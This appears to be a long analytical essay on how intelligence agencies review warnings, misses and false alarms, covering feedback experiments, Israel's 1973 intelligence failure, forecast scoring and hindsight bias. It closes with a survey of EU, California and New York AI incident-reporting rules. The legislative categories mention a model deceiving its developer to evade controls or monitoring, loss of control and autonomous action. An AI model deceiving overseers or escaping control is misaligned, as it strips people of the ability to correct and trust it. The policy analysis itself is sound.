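A review that counts only misses also can't show how an agency reduced them. The agency may have warned more readily, or it may have become better at telling attacks from quiet periods, for instance by recruiting a well-placed source. Suppose new sources raised the average score before an attack from 1.5 to 2.5, and the agency kept its cutoff at 2.0. Misses would again fall from about 7 to 3, but false alarms would stay at 23. Achieving the same reduction by warning more readily would add 134 false alarms, which the review would not count.

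### Experiments on one-sided feedback

Psychologists have tested what happens when people learn about only some of their mistakes, mostly in the opposite situation, where they discover their false alarms but not their misses. For example, a police officer who searches a suspect finds out whether he was carrying drugs, but she doesn't find out whether the people she let go were.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, describes an experiment in which Elwin and colleagues asked 64 people to pick out profitable companies using four pieces of information, such as the number of staff. Half of the companies were profitable. During training, 32 participants learned the result of all 120 of their decisions. The other 32 made 240 decisions but learned the result only for companies they had picked. In a final test on 60 companies with no feedback, the group trained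 with full feedback picked 52% and the other group picked 33%. People with one-sided feedback had apparently assumed that all the companies they rejected were unprofitable.

Ghaffarzadegan built a simple model of how this happens. In it, a person who learns of a mistake moves her threshold part of the way towards the evidence that misled her. False alarms raise the threshold and misses lower it. When she learns about both kinds of mistake, the threshold settles where the two effects balance. If she learns only about false alarms and counts every other decision as correct, the threshold can only rise.

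With both kinds of error reported, the same model predicts that the invented agency's cutoff will settle at about 2.05, close to the 2.0 it uses. If the agency learned only from misses, each one would lower the cutoff, which would keep falling as long as there were misses left to learn from. The model probably overstates this effect, because analysts know when a predicted attack hasn't come even if nobody investigates.

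*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin and colleagues, 2007) reports in its abstract that selective feedback did not impair performance. The group with selective feedback made twice as many training decisions, which may have helped. Moderate shifts in a threshold also do little damage when both errors are equally bad. If profitable companies were as easy to distinguish as attacks are for the invented agency, picking 33% of companies instead of 50% would lower the share of correct decisions only from about 77% to 74%. The damage could be much larger where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

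The size of the effect also depends on how common the event is. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, compared tasks in which the right answer was "yes" 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. At 50% and 80%, people who got feedback only after saying yes said yes less often than people with full feedback. At 20%, they ended up saying yes about as often, but took longer to get there. Surprise attacks are much rarer than the events in any of these tasks.

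*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, comes closer to the situation of an agency that hears mainly about its misses. They started from the finding that people who search for rare things, as airport screeners do, miss a large share of them. They suggested that searchers are trying to make about as many misses as false alarms. The invented agency would strike this balance with a cutoff of about 2.4, which gives 8 misses and 8 false alarms but catches only 2 attacks in 10.

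Schwark and colleagues used false feedback to make people believe they had missed more targets than they had. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that these people then found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. A series of inquiries into misses might affect analysts similarly, although an inquiry describes real misses and leaves out the false alarms, whereas Schwark and colleagues invented misses.

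Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest what analysts learn when there is no inquiry. They asked 60 people online to judge whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue, and included 51 of them in the results. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the scale, but only 10% of the next 400 did. When people were told after each dot whether they had been right, they became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue once blue dots were rare. Without feedback, they became more willing. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case.

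Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that when targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so people with feedback try to reduce them. People without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often than before, and may correct for that by saying it more. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, produced the same pattern, except that the no-feedback effect disappeared for people who had just done the version with feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, reported similar results for people looking for a letter T among Ls. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more Ts when they were rare, while the 98 who got none missed about as many as before but raised more false alarms.

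An agency watching for a rare attack gets something like full feedback, because each week it learns whether an attack happened. The laboratory evidence suggests that this experience should make its analysts slower to warn, since nearly all the mistakes they notice are false alarms. An inquiry into a miss would make them quicker to warn, which could be a useful correction, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to balance at the right threshold. The experiments are also a poor guide to the size of either effect, because participants made hundreds of quick decisions with nothing at stake, while an analyst may see one surprise attack in a career.

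### Israel's alarm of May 1973

A government can learn from a false alarm without holding an inquiry, and it may learn the wrong thing. Eli Zeira became head of Israeli military intelligence in October 1972. About six months later, according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), reports indicated that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army for war under the name Blue-White. Zeira disagreed, arguing that the Arab states knew they weren't ready for war.

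Zeira gave his assessment at a government meeting on April 24. Shalom (2024) says it rested on the belief that Egypt's leaders knew Israel was stronger and feared a crushing defeat. The Egyptian army stood down soon after Israel's preparations. Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and according to QOSHE's article, neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him after that.

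Being wrong in May seems to have weakened Elazar's position. A footnote in Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* reports that he lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and so could not influence his colleagues in October, when he was right. In terms of the threshold rule, the false alarm in May had made another one more damaging to Elazar personally, whatever harm it would have done to Israel.

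This is an often-repeated example of the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to believe the next warning, but the evidence for it is thin. Betts's source was a personal communication from the scholar Michael Handel in November 1977, four years after the war. Elazar also had a motive to explain his failure this way, because the Agranat Commission had blamed him for the army's lack of preparation.

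The cause of the alarm is also disputed. QOSHE's article says that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had intended to attack in May but postponed the war because President Hafez Assad of Syria needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, Zeira was right for the wrong reasons, and those who had warned of war were wrong mainly about the date. Nobody in Israel could have been expected to know about Assad's request that summer. But a reviewer could have pointed out that Egypt's standing down fit a postponement as well as it fit Zeira's theory, and so gave little reason to trust the theory more.

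*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects most of the familiar story. It argues from the minutes of government and general staff meetings that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that they called up reserves for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. It attributes the excitement to the arrival in Egypt that April of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft, because Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel. The government responded by telling the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, roughly when it came.

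If that is right, the spring assessment was closer to a hit than a false alarm, and it is unclear why Israel did not act on its own directive in the autumn. The spring alarm could still have damaged Elazar's credibility, because most people remembered it as one that Zeira had been right to doubt.

According to QOSHE's article, Israel had already received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources in September when King Hussein of Jordan flew in on September 25 to give another. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) finds that Elazar had a clear approach to managing risk, and that on October 5, the day before the attack, he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line. But he did not have the reserves, which the government did not mobilise until the morning of the attack. After the war, he said in JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*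 that if Israel had called them up 24 or 48 hours earlier, the war would "undoubtedly have looked different".

The May alarm might therefore have weakened the expensive response more than the cheap one. Elazar's position is consistent with this, but one episode isn't enough to separate the alarm's effect on the delay from the effects of Zeira's confidence and the cost of mobilising.

Grabo gives another example, from Korea in 1950. Chinese forces intervened late and then delayed their counteroffensive while American and other UN troops advanced towards the Chinese border. She thought this delay contributed to a false belief that the Chinese would not attack at all. In general, she thought that the more seemingly false warnings people receive, the more likely they are to ignore the valid one. She also thought that intelligence agencies could not hold back a warning merely because the attack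 might be postponed, and that a better agency would detect preparations earlier and so be more likely to seem wrong.

### Measuring the cry-wolf effect

Tornado forecasters face the same trade-off as warning analysts, but they have many more cases. By some estimates, three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different shares of false warnings. With other factors held constant, places where the share was one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held when they calculated the share over areas of different sizes and periods of different lengths.

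This is better evidence than any single story about generals, but it comes from comparing places rather than from an experiment, and places with more false alarms may differ in ways the economists couldn't measure. Oddly, survey research found that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted how people responded to warnings, but not how high they thought the rate was. Perhaps people react to false alarms without consciously counting them. There is also some evidence that false alarms harm a forecaster's credibility less when people understand why the warning was wrong.

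Forecasters have acted on the idea that false alarms matter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes US forecasters missing more storms while Simmons defends the benefits of fewer false alarms. Because forecasters record both false alarms and misses, they could use figures for both to discuss whether they chose the right balance.

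Because of the cry-wolf effect, an intelligence agency has reason to count more than the direct cost of a false alarm. If each false alarm makes leaders a little less likely to act on the next warning, that loss belongs in C_fa, and the rational threshold is higher than the cost of mobilising alone would suggest. As with worst-case analysis, inattention could cancel the benefit of a lower cutoff. When the invented agency moves its cutoff from 2.0 to 1.0, the benefit would be lost if leaders who had acted on every warning came to act on fewer than about 45% of them.

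The tornado estimates are not obviously large enough to have that effect, but they are for householders deciding whether to shelter for half an hour. A head of government receives fewer warnings, faces far greater consequences from acting on each, and can ask the analyst how good the evidence is. Those differences could make the cry-wolf effect stronger or weaker, and we can't tell which from the tornado figures.

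### Do agencies warn too often?

A high proportion of false alarms doesn't show that an agency warns too often. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the invented agency does the least harm with a cutoff of about 0.74. It would then give about 226 false alarms and 8 hits, so about 97% of its warnings would be wrong. An agency warns too often only if it warns when the chance of attack is too low to justify a warning, given the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Measuring this requires both the chance and the relative harm, and most agencies record neither.

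Some episodes look like overcorrection after a miss. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been far more advanced than US agencies had believed. In 2002 the agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, and having been fooled once may have made them readier to assume that Saddam Hussein was hiding something. In November 1977, days before Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, said publicly that Egypt was preparing for war and that the visit might be a deception like the one before the 1973 war. Sadat signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979.

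Other episodes suggest that inquiries into misses do not make agencies much quicker to warn. Israel's failure in 1973 led to perhaps the best-known post-mortem of a missed attack outside the United States, yet fifty years later senior Israeli officers dismissed their own analysts' reports about Hamas. US agencies failed to foresee the Cyprus crisis and India's nuclear test in 1974, while Colby's programme of post-mortems was under way. A much lower threshold for warning should have made such failures less common, although Betts would say that the lessons had worn off.

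Neither list is good evidence, because people remember these cases for how they ended, and an agency will make both kinds of mistake whether it warns too often or too rarely.

Grabo's observations of analysts at work are more useful, since she did not collect them only from disasters. She described a natural tendency to put off a judgement until more evidence arrived. Analysts did this partly from fear of being wrong, but she also thought that those with rigorous academic training found it harder to draw conclusions from evidence that was inadequate, conflicting and likely to change the next day. Even analysts who turned out to be right had been full of doubt. This is evidence against the idea that analysts habitually overwarn, though it comes from one person who spent her career trying to get warnings heard.

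Inquiries into misses may change how analysts write more than how readily they warn. An analyst who expects an inquiry can protect herself by mentioning many dangers in vague terms. If an attack follows, she can point to the sentence that mentioned it. If none does, the sentence will probably be forgotten. Grabo noted that people read different odds into phrases such as "it is likely", even after discussing the same evidence at length. She also insisted that a decision-maker must know that he has been warned. By that standard, a vague sentence in a long report is hardly a warning, though investigators could later count it as one.

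The effect of one-sided reviews is hard to detect from published cases. A researcher would have to compare an agency's warnings before and after a major inquiry, including those that came to nothing, and know what probability the analysts meant by each. If analysts had recorded their forecasts as numerical probabilities, scoring those against events would show whether the probabilities ran too high or too low. The scores wouldn't show whether the agency's threshold for warning was right, because that also depends on how much harm the government thinks a false alarm does.

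## Ways to review successes, false alarms and quiet periods

An agency can review its work without waiting for a disaster if its analysts record numerical forecasts and someone later compares them with events. This guards against hindsight bias, because nobody has to remember what an analyst believed. It also avoids selection on the outcome, because the comparison includes both the forecasts that came true and those that didn't.

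### Scoring written forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives the example of an analyst who assigns an event a 70% probability. If the event happens, her score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and if it doesn't, her score is (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49. Reviewers average the scores over many forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

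Analysts can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. An analyst who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, where lower is better. She would expect 0.30 if she claimed to be certain and 0.25 if she said 50%.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. Two outside experts then determined whether each event had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as

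0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016.

The 0.240 is the variance of the outcomes, which is the score someone would get by assigning every event the overall base rate. The 0.182 measures discrimination, or how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The 0.016 is the penalty for poor calibration, the mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. The forecasts therefore explained about 76% of the variance in outcomes (0.182/0.240), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

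The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts became cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers.

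They also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards, for example by changing 75% to 90%. This cut the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, but they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The correction would also be dangerous for warning, because it changes 10% to zero. One of the Canadian forecasts put the chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months at 10%. By Grabo's reasoning, a chance of that size can justify dispersing a fleet. Most of the Canadians' 10% forecasts were about other subjects, so the low frequency of those events doesn't show that 10% was too high for a war.

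Other officials make the opposite error and are overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman analysed 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. They were especially prone to false positives, and two minutes of training made them noticeably less overconfident. These were quick survey answers, whereas managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, so both results may be right. But an agency can't safely assume that it shares either group's errors until it has scored its own forecasts.

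It matters which way an agency errs, because a correction in the wrong direction makes its judgments worse. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that general warnings against overconfidence will make analysts underconfident. An inquiry that examines only misses carries the same risk of overcorrection.

### Forecasts in words

The usual objection to scoring is that intelligence reports are too vague. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

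Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about 16% of the forecasts for using words such as "could" and "might", and about a fifth of the rest because it was unclear whether the event had happened. When they added the forecasts without numbers and counted each as 50%, the average score worsened to 0.097, which is still good.

Researchers can also convert a report's verbal forecasts into probabilities afterwards. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman had analysts read the forecasts in ten published intelligence products, including the main judgements of two US national estimates, and say what probability the wording of each implied. They found the products reasonably well calibrated. Stastny and Lehner (2018) used the same method in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the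 US intelligence community prediction market* found that the probabilities readers assigned to the reports in this later study correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so the readers may partly have been reading their own opinions into the text.

A fixed table for converting verbal forecasts into numbers avoids that problem. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* used one and could code 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. The coded forecasts were also accurate and underconfident. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretation of the words. A good score based on a fixed table may therefore overstate how well the reports informed their readers.

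Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts keep their published wording but internally log a numerical probability and a deadline for the predicted event. "Likely to be deposed soon" can be scored fairly only if it has a date, as in "likely to be deposed by 31 December 2015." Vagueness is therefore a serious obstacle to scoring old reports, but an agency could start logging probabilities and deadlines for new ones at once.

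### Forecasts of rare attacks

Forecasts of rare events are harder to evaluate. A variance of 0.240 implies that the events the Canadian analysts forecast happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. The invented agency faces attacks in only 1% of weeks. An analyst there who wrote "1%" every week would score 0.0099, far better than the Canadians, despite providing no useful information. An analyst who drew exactly the right probability from each week's evidence would average about 0.0093. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, even over 1,000 weeks.

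Friedman and Zeckhauser describe another rule, which scores an analyst by the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. Suppose one analyst gave an attack a 0.1% chance and another gave it 5%. If the attack happens, their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.903, which look almost equally bad. Their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −3.0, a much clearer difference between the analyst who practically ruled it out and the one who raised some alarm. But under this rule, one attack can dominate years of records.

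An agency could instead score forecasts of events that are more common than attacks and can precede them, such as military call-ups, large exercises and border closures. This would give it more data, but an analyst who is good at predicting exercises might still be poor at predicting wars.

### Drawing a sample of files

Scores measure how accurate forecasts were but don't explain why. To find causes, reviewers have to read files, and they can't read all of them. If they choose files at random, or before anyone knows the outcomes, public anger won't determine which ones they study. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that the office of the US Director of National Intelligence could choose a subset of products for continuing evaluation, though agencies would trust a sample more if nobody could pick flattering or embarrassing cases.

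The sample should include cases with no warning, because reading every tenth warning would turn up only hits and false alarms. The invented agency could read the files on all 10 attacks, 10 of its 23 false alarms and 30 of its 967 correct silences, for a total of 50.

Attacks make up 20% of these files but only 1% of real periods, so counting files can overstate the chance of attack. In the earlier example of a worthless indicator, the adversary cancelled leave in nine periods out of ten whatever it was planning. Reviewers would find cancelled leave in 9 attack files and about 36 quiet ones, and might conclude that an attack follows cancelled leave 20% of the time. They should instead compare how often leave was cancelled in attack files and in quiet ones. Both rates are 90%, so the chance of attack is still 1% when leave is cancelled.

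A small sample can show that a common indicator is useless, but not that a rare one is reliable. Suppose the adversary moved bridging equipment before 3 of the 10 attacks, and reviewers found no such movement in a sample of 30 correct silences. Movements could still have occurred in nearly 10% of all correct silences, or more than 90 periods, in which case an attack would follow only about 3% of movements. Even if reviewers found no movement in 300 silences, there could still be about 10 periods with one. Searching the agency's databases for every occurrence of a single indicator would be better than having people read whole files.

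Reviewers also disagree with each other, as Holland's comparison of four reviews of the Cuban missile crisis showed. Mandel and Tetlock complain that agencies pay almost no attention to this inconsistency. Agencies could measure it by having two people separately review some of the same files. Mandel and Barnes did this with 50 forecasts, and their two experts agreed about the outcome 90% of the time. Reviewers would probably agree less often about whether an analyst had reasoned well.

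These reviews take time, but less than an inquiry. Abbot Smith, an American intelligence official, doubted that anyone could score nearly 20 years of estimates, because they contained at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by assessing one judgement a day each. That assumes they work every day of the year. With weekends and holidays off, it would take five people. Reading whole files is slower. Two reviewers spending three days each on every file in the sample of 50 would need 300 working days in total, or about 16 a year over the invented agency's 1,000 weeks (19 years). A real agency watches many adversaries and would need more, but a small permanent staff could still do the work.

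### Reviewers who don't know the outcome

Reviewing a random sample of cases doesn't remove hindsight bias. One remedy is to give reviewers the file as it stood on the day of the decision and hide what happened next.

The evidence for this comes mostly from fields other than intelligence. In a 1991 study by the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and two colleagues, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases where patients had been injured. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Knowing about the flood made a similar difference in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, and hiding the outcome would have prevented both differences.

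But blind reviewers can often guess the outcome. Few people could read a file from September 1973 on the Egyptian army without recognising it. Staff who know the outcome may also choose the documents, and they can reveal it by filling the file with reports of troop movements. It is safer for the agency to save everything the analyst has in front of her while she is doing the work.

Reviewers can also infer outcomes from how cases were selected. If an agency reviews only misses, hiding the outcome is pointless because everyone knows the attack came. Even the sample of 50 files distorts reviewers' estimates. When the invented agency's evidence scores 2, the chance of attack is 6.2%, but a reviewer who knows that one file in five ended in an attack should put it at about 62%. That estimate is correct for the sample but far higher than what the analyst should have thought. Reviewers therefore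 need to know and use the real base rate, or the sample has to contain many more quiet periods.

Reviewers eventually need to know what the adversary was doing, so keeping the outcome secret for the whole review isn't practical. They could write down a judgement of the analyst's work before learning the outcome and again afterwards. The first judgement would be fairer, and the difference between the two would show how much the outcome had influenced that reviewer.

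### Reducing the bias in people who know

Reviewers of a famous attack can't be blind to its outcome, so psychologists have looked for ways to reduce hindsight bias in people who already know what happened. The best-known technique is to ask them to explain how things could have ended differently. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues asked 194 neuropsychologists to judge the probability of three possible diagnoses for a patient. Among those who knew which diagnosis was supposedly correct, fewer showed hindsight bias if they first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be right.

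Asking people for too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways the war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently showed more hindsight bias than those who had to list two. Listing ten is difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the actual result had been likely.

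According to Fischhoff, telling people about hindsight bias usually fails to reduce it, but it worked with novices in a recent study. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. The novices showed significant hindsight bias, and making them aware of the bias reduced it. The professionals showed no significant bias and knew more about biases in general.

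This is encouraging for inquiries staffed by experts, but the groups were small, with about 16 people each if the 49 professionals were spread evenly over the three conditions. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found (d = 0.60) only a little over a third of the time. Weber and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and it can't show that experts are immune.

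No technique reliably removes the bias, and the share that remains varies too much between studies for a single figure to be useful. A partial reduction can still matter. In the invented negligence case, hindsight raised the estimate from a fair 3% to almost 6%, above the 5% threshold for negligence. If a technique removed half of that effect, measured in log odds, the estimate would be about 4.2% and the defendant would win.

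### Near misses

Aviation investigators can study near misses as well as crashes. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in much the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

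In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, began funding a confidential reporting system that NASA runs. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes their names. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Because the regulator doesn't run the system, people have less reason to fear that their reports will be used against them.

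Near-miss reports in aviation add cases in which something went wrong but no disaster followed, so they partly correct the bias that comes from studying only disasters. They leave out flights on which nothing went wrong. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report, so analysts can't use the reports to calculate how often a mistake happens.

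Intelligence agencies have near misses too. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher, once delayed a junior analyst's assessment of a Latin American country because it contradicted his own view. He soon turned out to be wrong. In an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016), Davis recounts that the assessment luckily appeared in time for the CIA to win praise. The case counted as a success and no post-mortem would have examined it, although the same delay would have produced a miss if the timing had been slightly worse.

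An intelligence version of the aviation system could collect such stories, along with cases in which urgent reports sat unread in a week when nothing happened. It would be harder to run. A pilot is one of many thousands, but only two CIA analysts covered Iranian politics before the revolution, so removing a name would hardly hide who had written a report. Some lessons couldn't be shared with other agencies, because describing the mistake might reveal a source.

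### The CIA's course on successes and failures

From 1983 to 1992, Davis also ran a CIA course, the Seminar on Intelligence Successes and Failures, in which analysts presented informal case studies of their own work. According to a story Davis heard from a training official, CIA director William Casey had asked for the course because he had a low opinion of the analysts and thought they should at least learn from their mistakes. Bruce, who took the first course, recalls learning to see a problem from the policymaker's position and to look for possible errors before briefing anyone.

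Looking at successes affected Davis's view of "mind-set", an expert's settled picture of how a country or government normally works. Post-mortems blame mind-set more than anything else, and Davis agreed that it had misled experts before October 1973 and the fall of the Berlin Wall. But he pointed out that it produces satisfactory judgements most of the time, because events usually continue in the same direction. He compared it to a nuclear power plant, which is excellent for production between meltdowns. Someone who had read only the post-mortems might tell analysts to abandon their mind-sets, which would probably make their everyday work worse.

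Davis's own record shows that an analyst can be both right and wrong about the same country. He twice won recognition for predicting military coups, then misjudged when the soldiers would hand power back to civilians, once by 12 years and once by more than 20. Reviewers who examined only the coups would have formed a very different opinion of him from reviewers who examined only the handovers.

Davis proposed a rule for assigning blame. Analysts are to blame if they didn't use a standard method that would have given a sound judgement. If they didn't use it because managers let other priorities crowd it out, the managers are to blame, and if leaders blocked it for political reasons, the leaders are. If no available method would have worked, Davis would "blame history". The rule is sensible, but hindsight can easily make a reviewer think that a method would have worked. The reviewer could test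 this by giving the original file to analysts who use the method and don't know what happened.

The course is only weak evidence that reviewing successes helps, because the presenters knew how their cases had ended and nobody seems to have measured whether students made better forecasts afterwards. Such testing is often missing. Mandel and Tetlock quote Heuer, who did much to warn analysts about bias, as preferring his "common sense judgment" to experiments on one of his own techniques.

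### Wirtz on intelligence autopsies

Wirtz discusses post-mortems of successes as well as failures in an article on what he calls the intelligence autopsy. He had worked with Jervis on the review of the mistaken Iraq estimate. According to Defense Media Network, they tried to reconstruct what analysts had been thinking and how they interpreted the information they received. This approach can be used just as well after a correct warning, because it doesn't assume that somebody made a mistake. Wirtz told the outlet that the CIA had at first resisted Jervis's earlier review of Iran, but that US agencies had since embraced post-mortems.

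The Iraq case also included a success that hardly anyone noticed. Wirtz argues that a decade of sanctions, inspections and military pressure had kept Saddam Hussein from restarting his weapons programmes. Neither the agencies nor policymakers assessed how well this policy was working, and he thinks their failure to recognise its success helped bring about the war. Reviewers of the policy in 2001 might have asked what Iraq would look like if the pressure had succeeded, and whether the evidence matched. Wirtz says US intelligence agencies still don't regard assessing policy as their job.

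### Warnings that may have prevented an attack

A self-negating warning raises the same problem, because reviewers can't judge it without knowing what the government did in response. Analysts could help by writing two forecasts, such as a 40% chance of attack if the government does nothing and 10% if it puts its forces on alert. About 15% of the judgements in the Canadian reports were already conditional in this way, though Mandel and Barnes left them out of their analysis. If the government goes on alert, reviewers can score only the 10% forecast, so the analyst's claim about what the alert prevented remains untested.

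Reviewers should therefore report such cases as unresolved instead of counting them all as false alarms. In the example where the invented agency's warnings persuaded the adversary to call off two attacks, the agency's record was 1 hit and 25 apparent false alarms. Suppose reviewers found, from the adversary's movements after each response, that up to 5 of those 25 warnings might have prevented an attack. They could then report that between 1 and 6 of the 26 warnings (4% to 23%) were correct. This range includes the true figure of 3, while a reviewer who counted only attacks that happened would have reported 1.

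## AI incident reviews and the events they leave out

Like a warning agency, a company that develops AI models has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, delay or withdraw. Restricting a model that would have done serious harm is a hit, and restricting one that would not have is a false alarm. Leaving a model unrestricted is a miss if it does serious harm and a correct silence if it does not.

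In an AI incident review, a developer, evaluator or authority investigates harm or unauthorised behaviour involving an AI system. Since 2024 the EU, California and New York have each defined the incidents that developers must report. A report usually leads to a review, because the EU expects developers to look for the cause and the two states require an office to examine each report.

### What developers have to report

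Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

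Every item on the list is a harm that has already happened, so a company whose system nearly kills someone has nothing to report. Yet the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about the new duty, gives early detection of risks as one of the duty's aims. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, so two companies could classify the same event differently.

The rules cover some false alarms raised by AI systems. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A similar arrest in the EU could count as an infringement of fundamental rights. But a company that restricts a safe model for fear of what it might do doesn't have to report the restriction as an incident, however much it costs.

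In its draft guidance on this duty, the European Commission (2025) left out the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can instead sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting their own obligations under the Act. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It asks for data on near misses only in reports on serious incidents, as the last of nine items, and only if the near misses seem connected to the incident. A developer with 50 near misses and no serious incident has none to report under this commitment. Regulators will therefore see only the near misses that came before serious incidents, and can't work out how often a near miss leads to one.

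California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage.
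3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can happen without harm, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators had narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents "that actually result in harm" in response to opponents' objections. The first category would not cover the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone with them. The European code counts the copying of weights among the cybersecurity breaches that a developer must report within five days.

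New York narrowed its definition too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered four kinds of harmless event, provided that they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". They were a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. The Senate's replacement text, *S. 8828*, drops these and copies California's four categories. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

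| Rule | Does it cover events without harm? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code, most capable models | Some cybersecurity breaches; near misses only as background to a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
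| New York, as first passed in 2025 | Four kinds, if they were evidence of increased risk | 72 hours |
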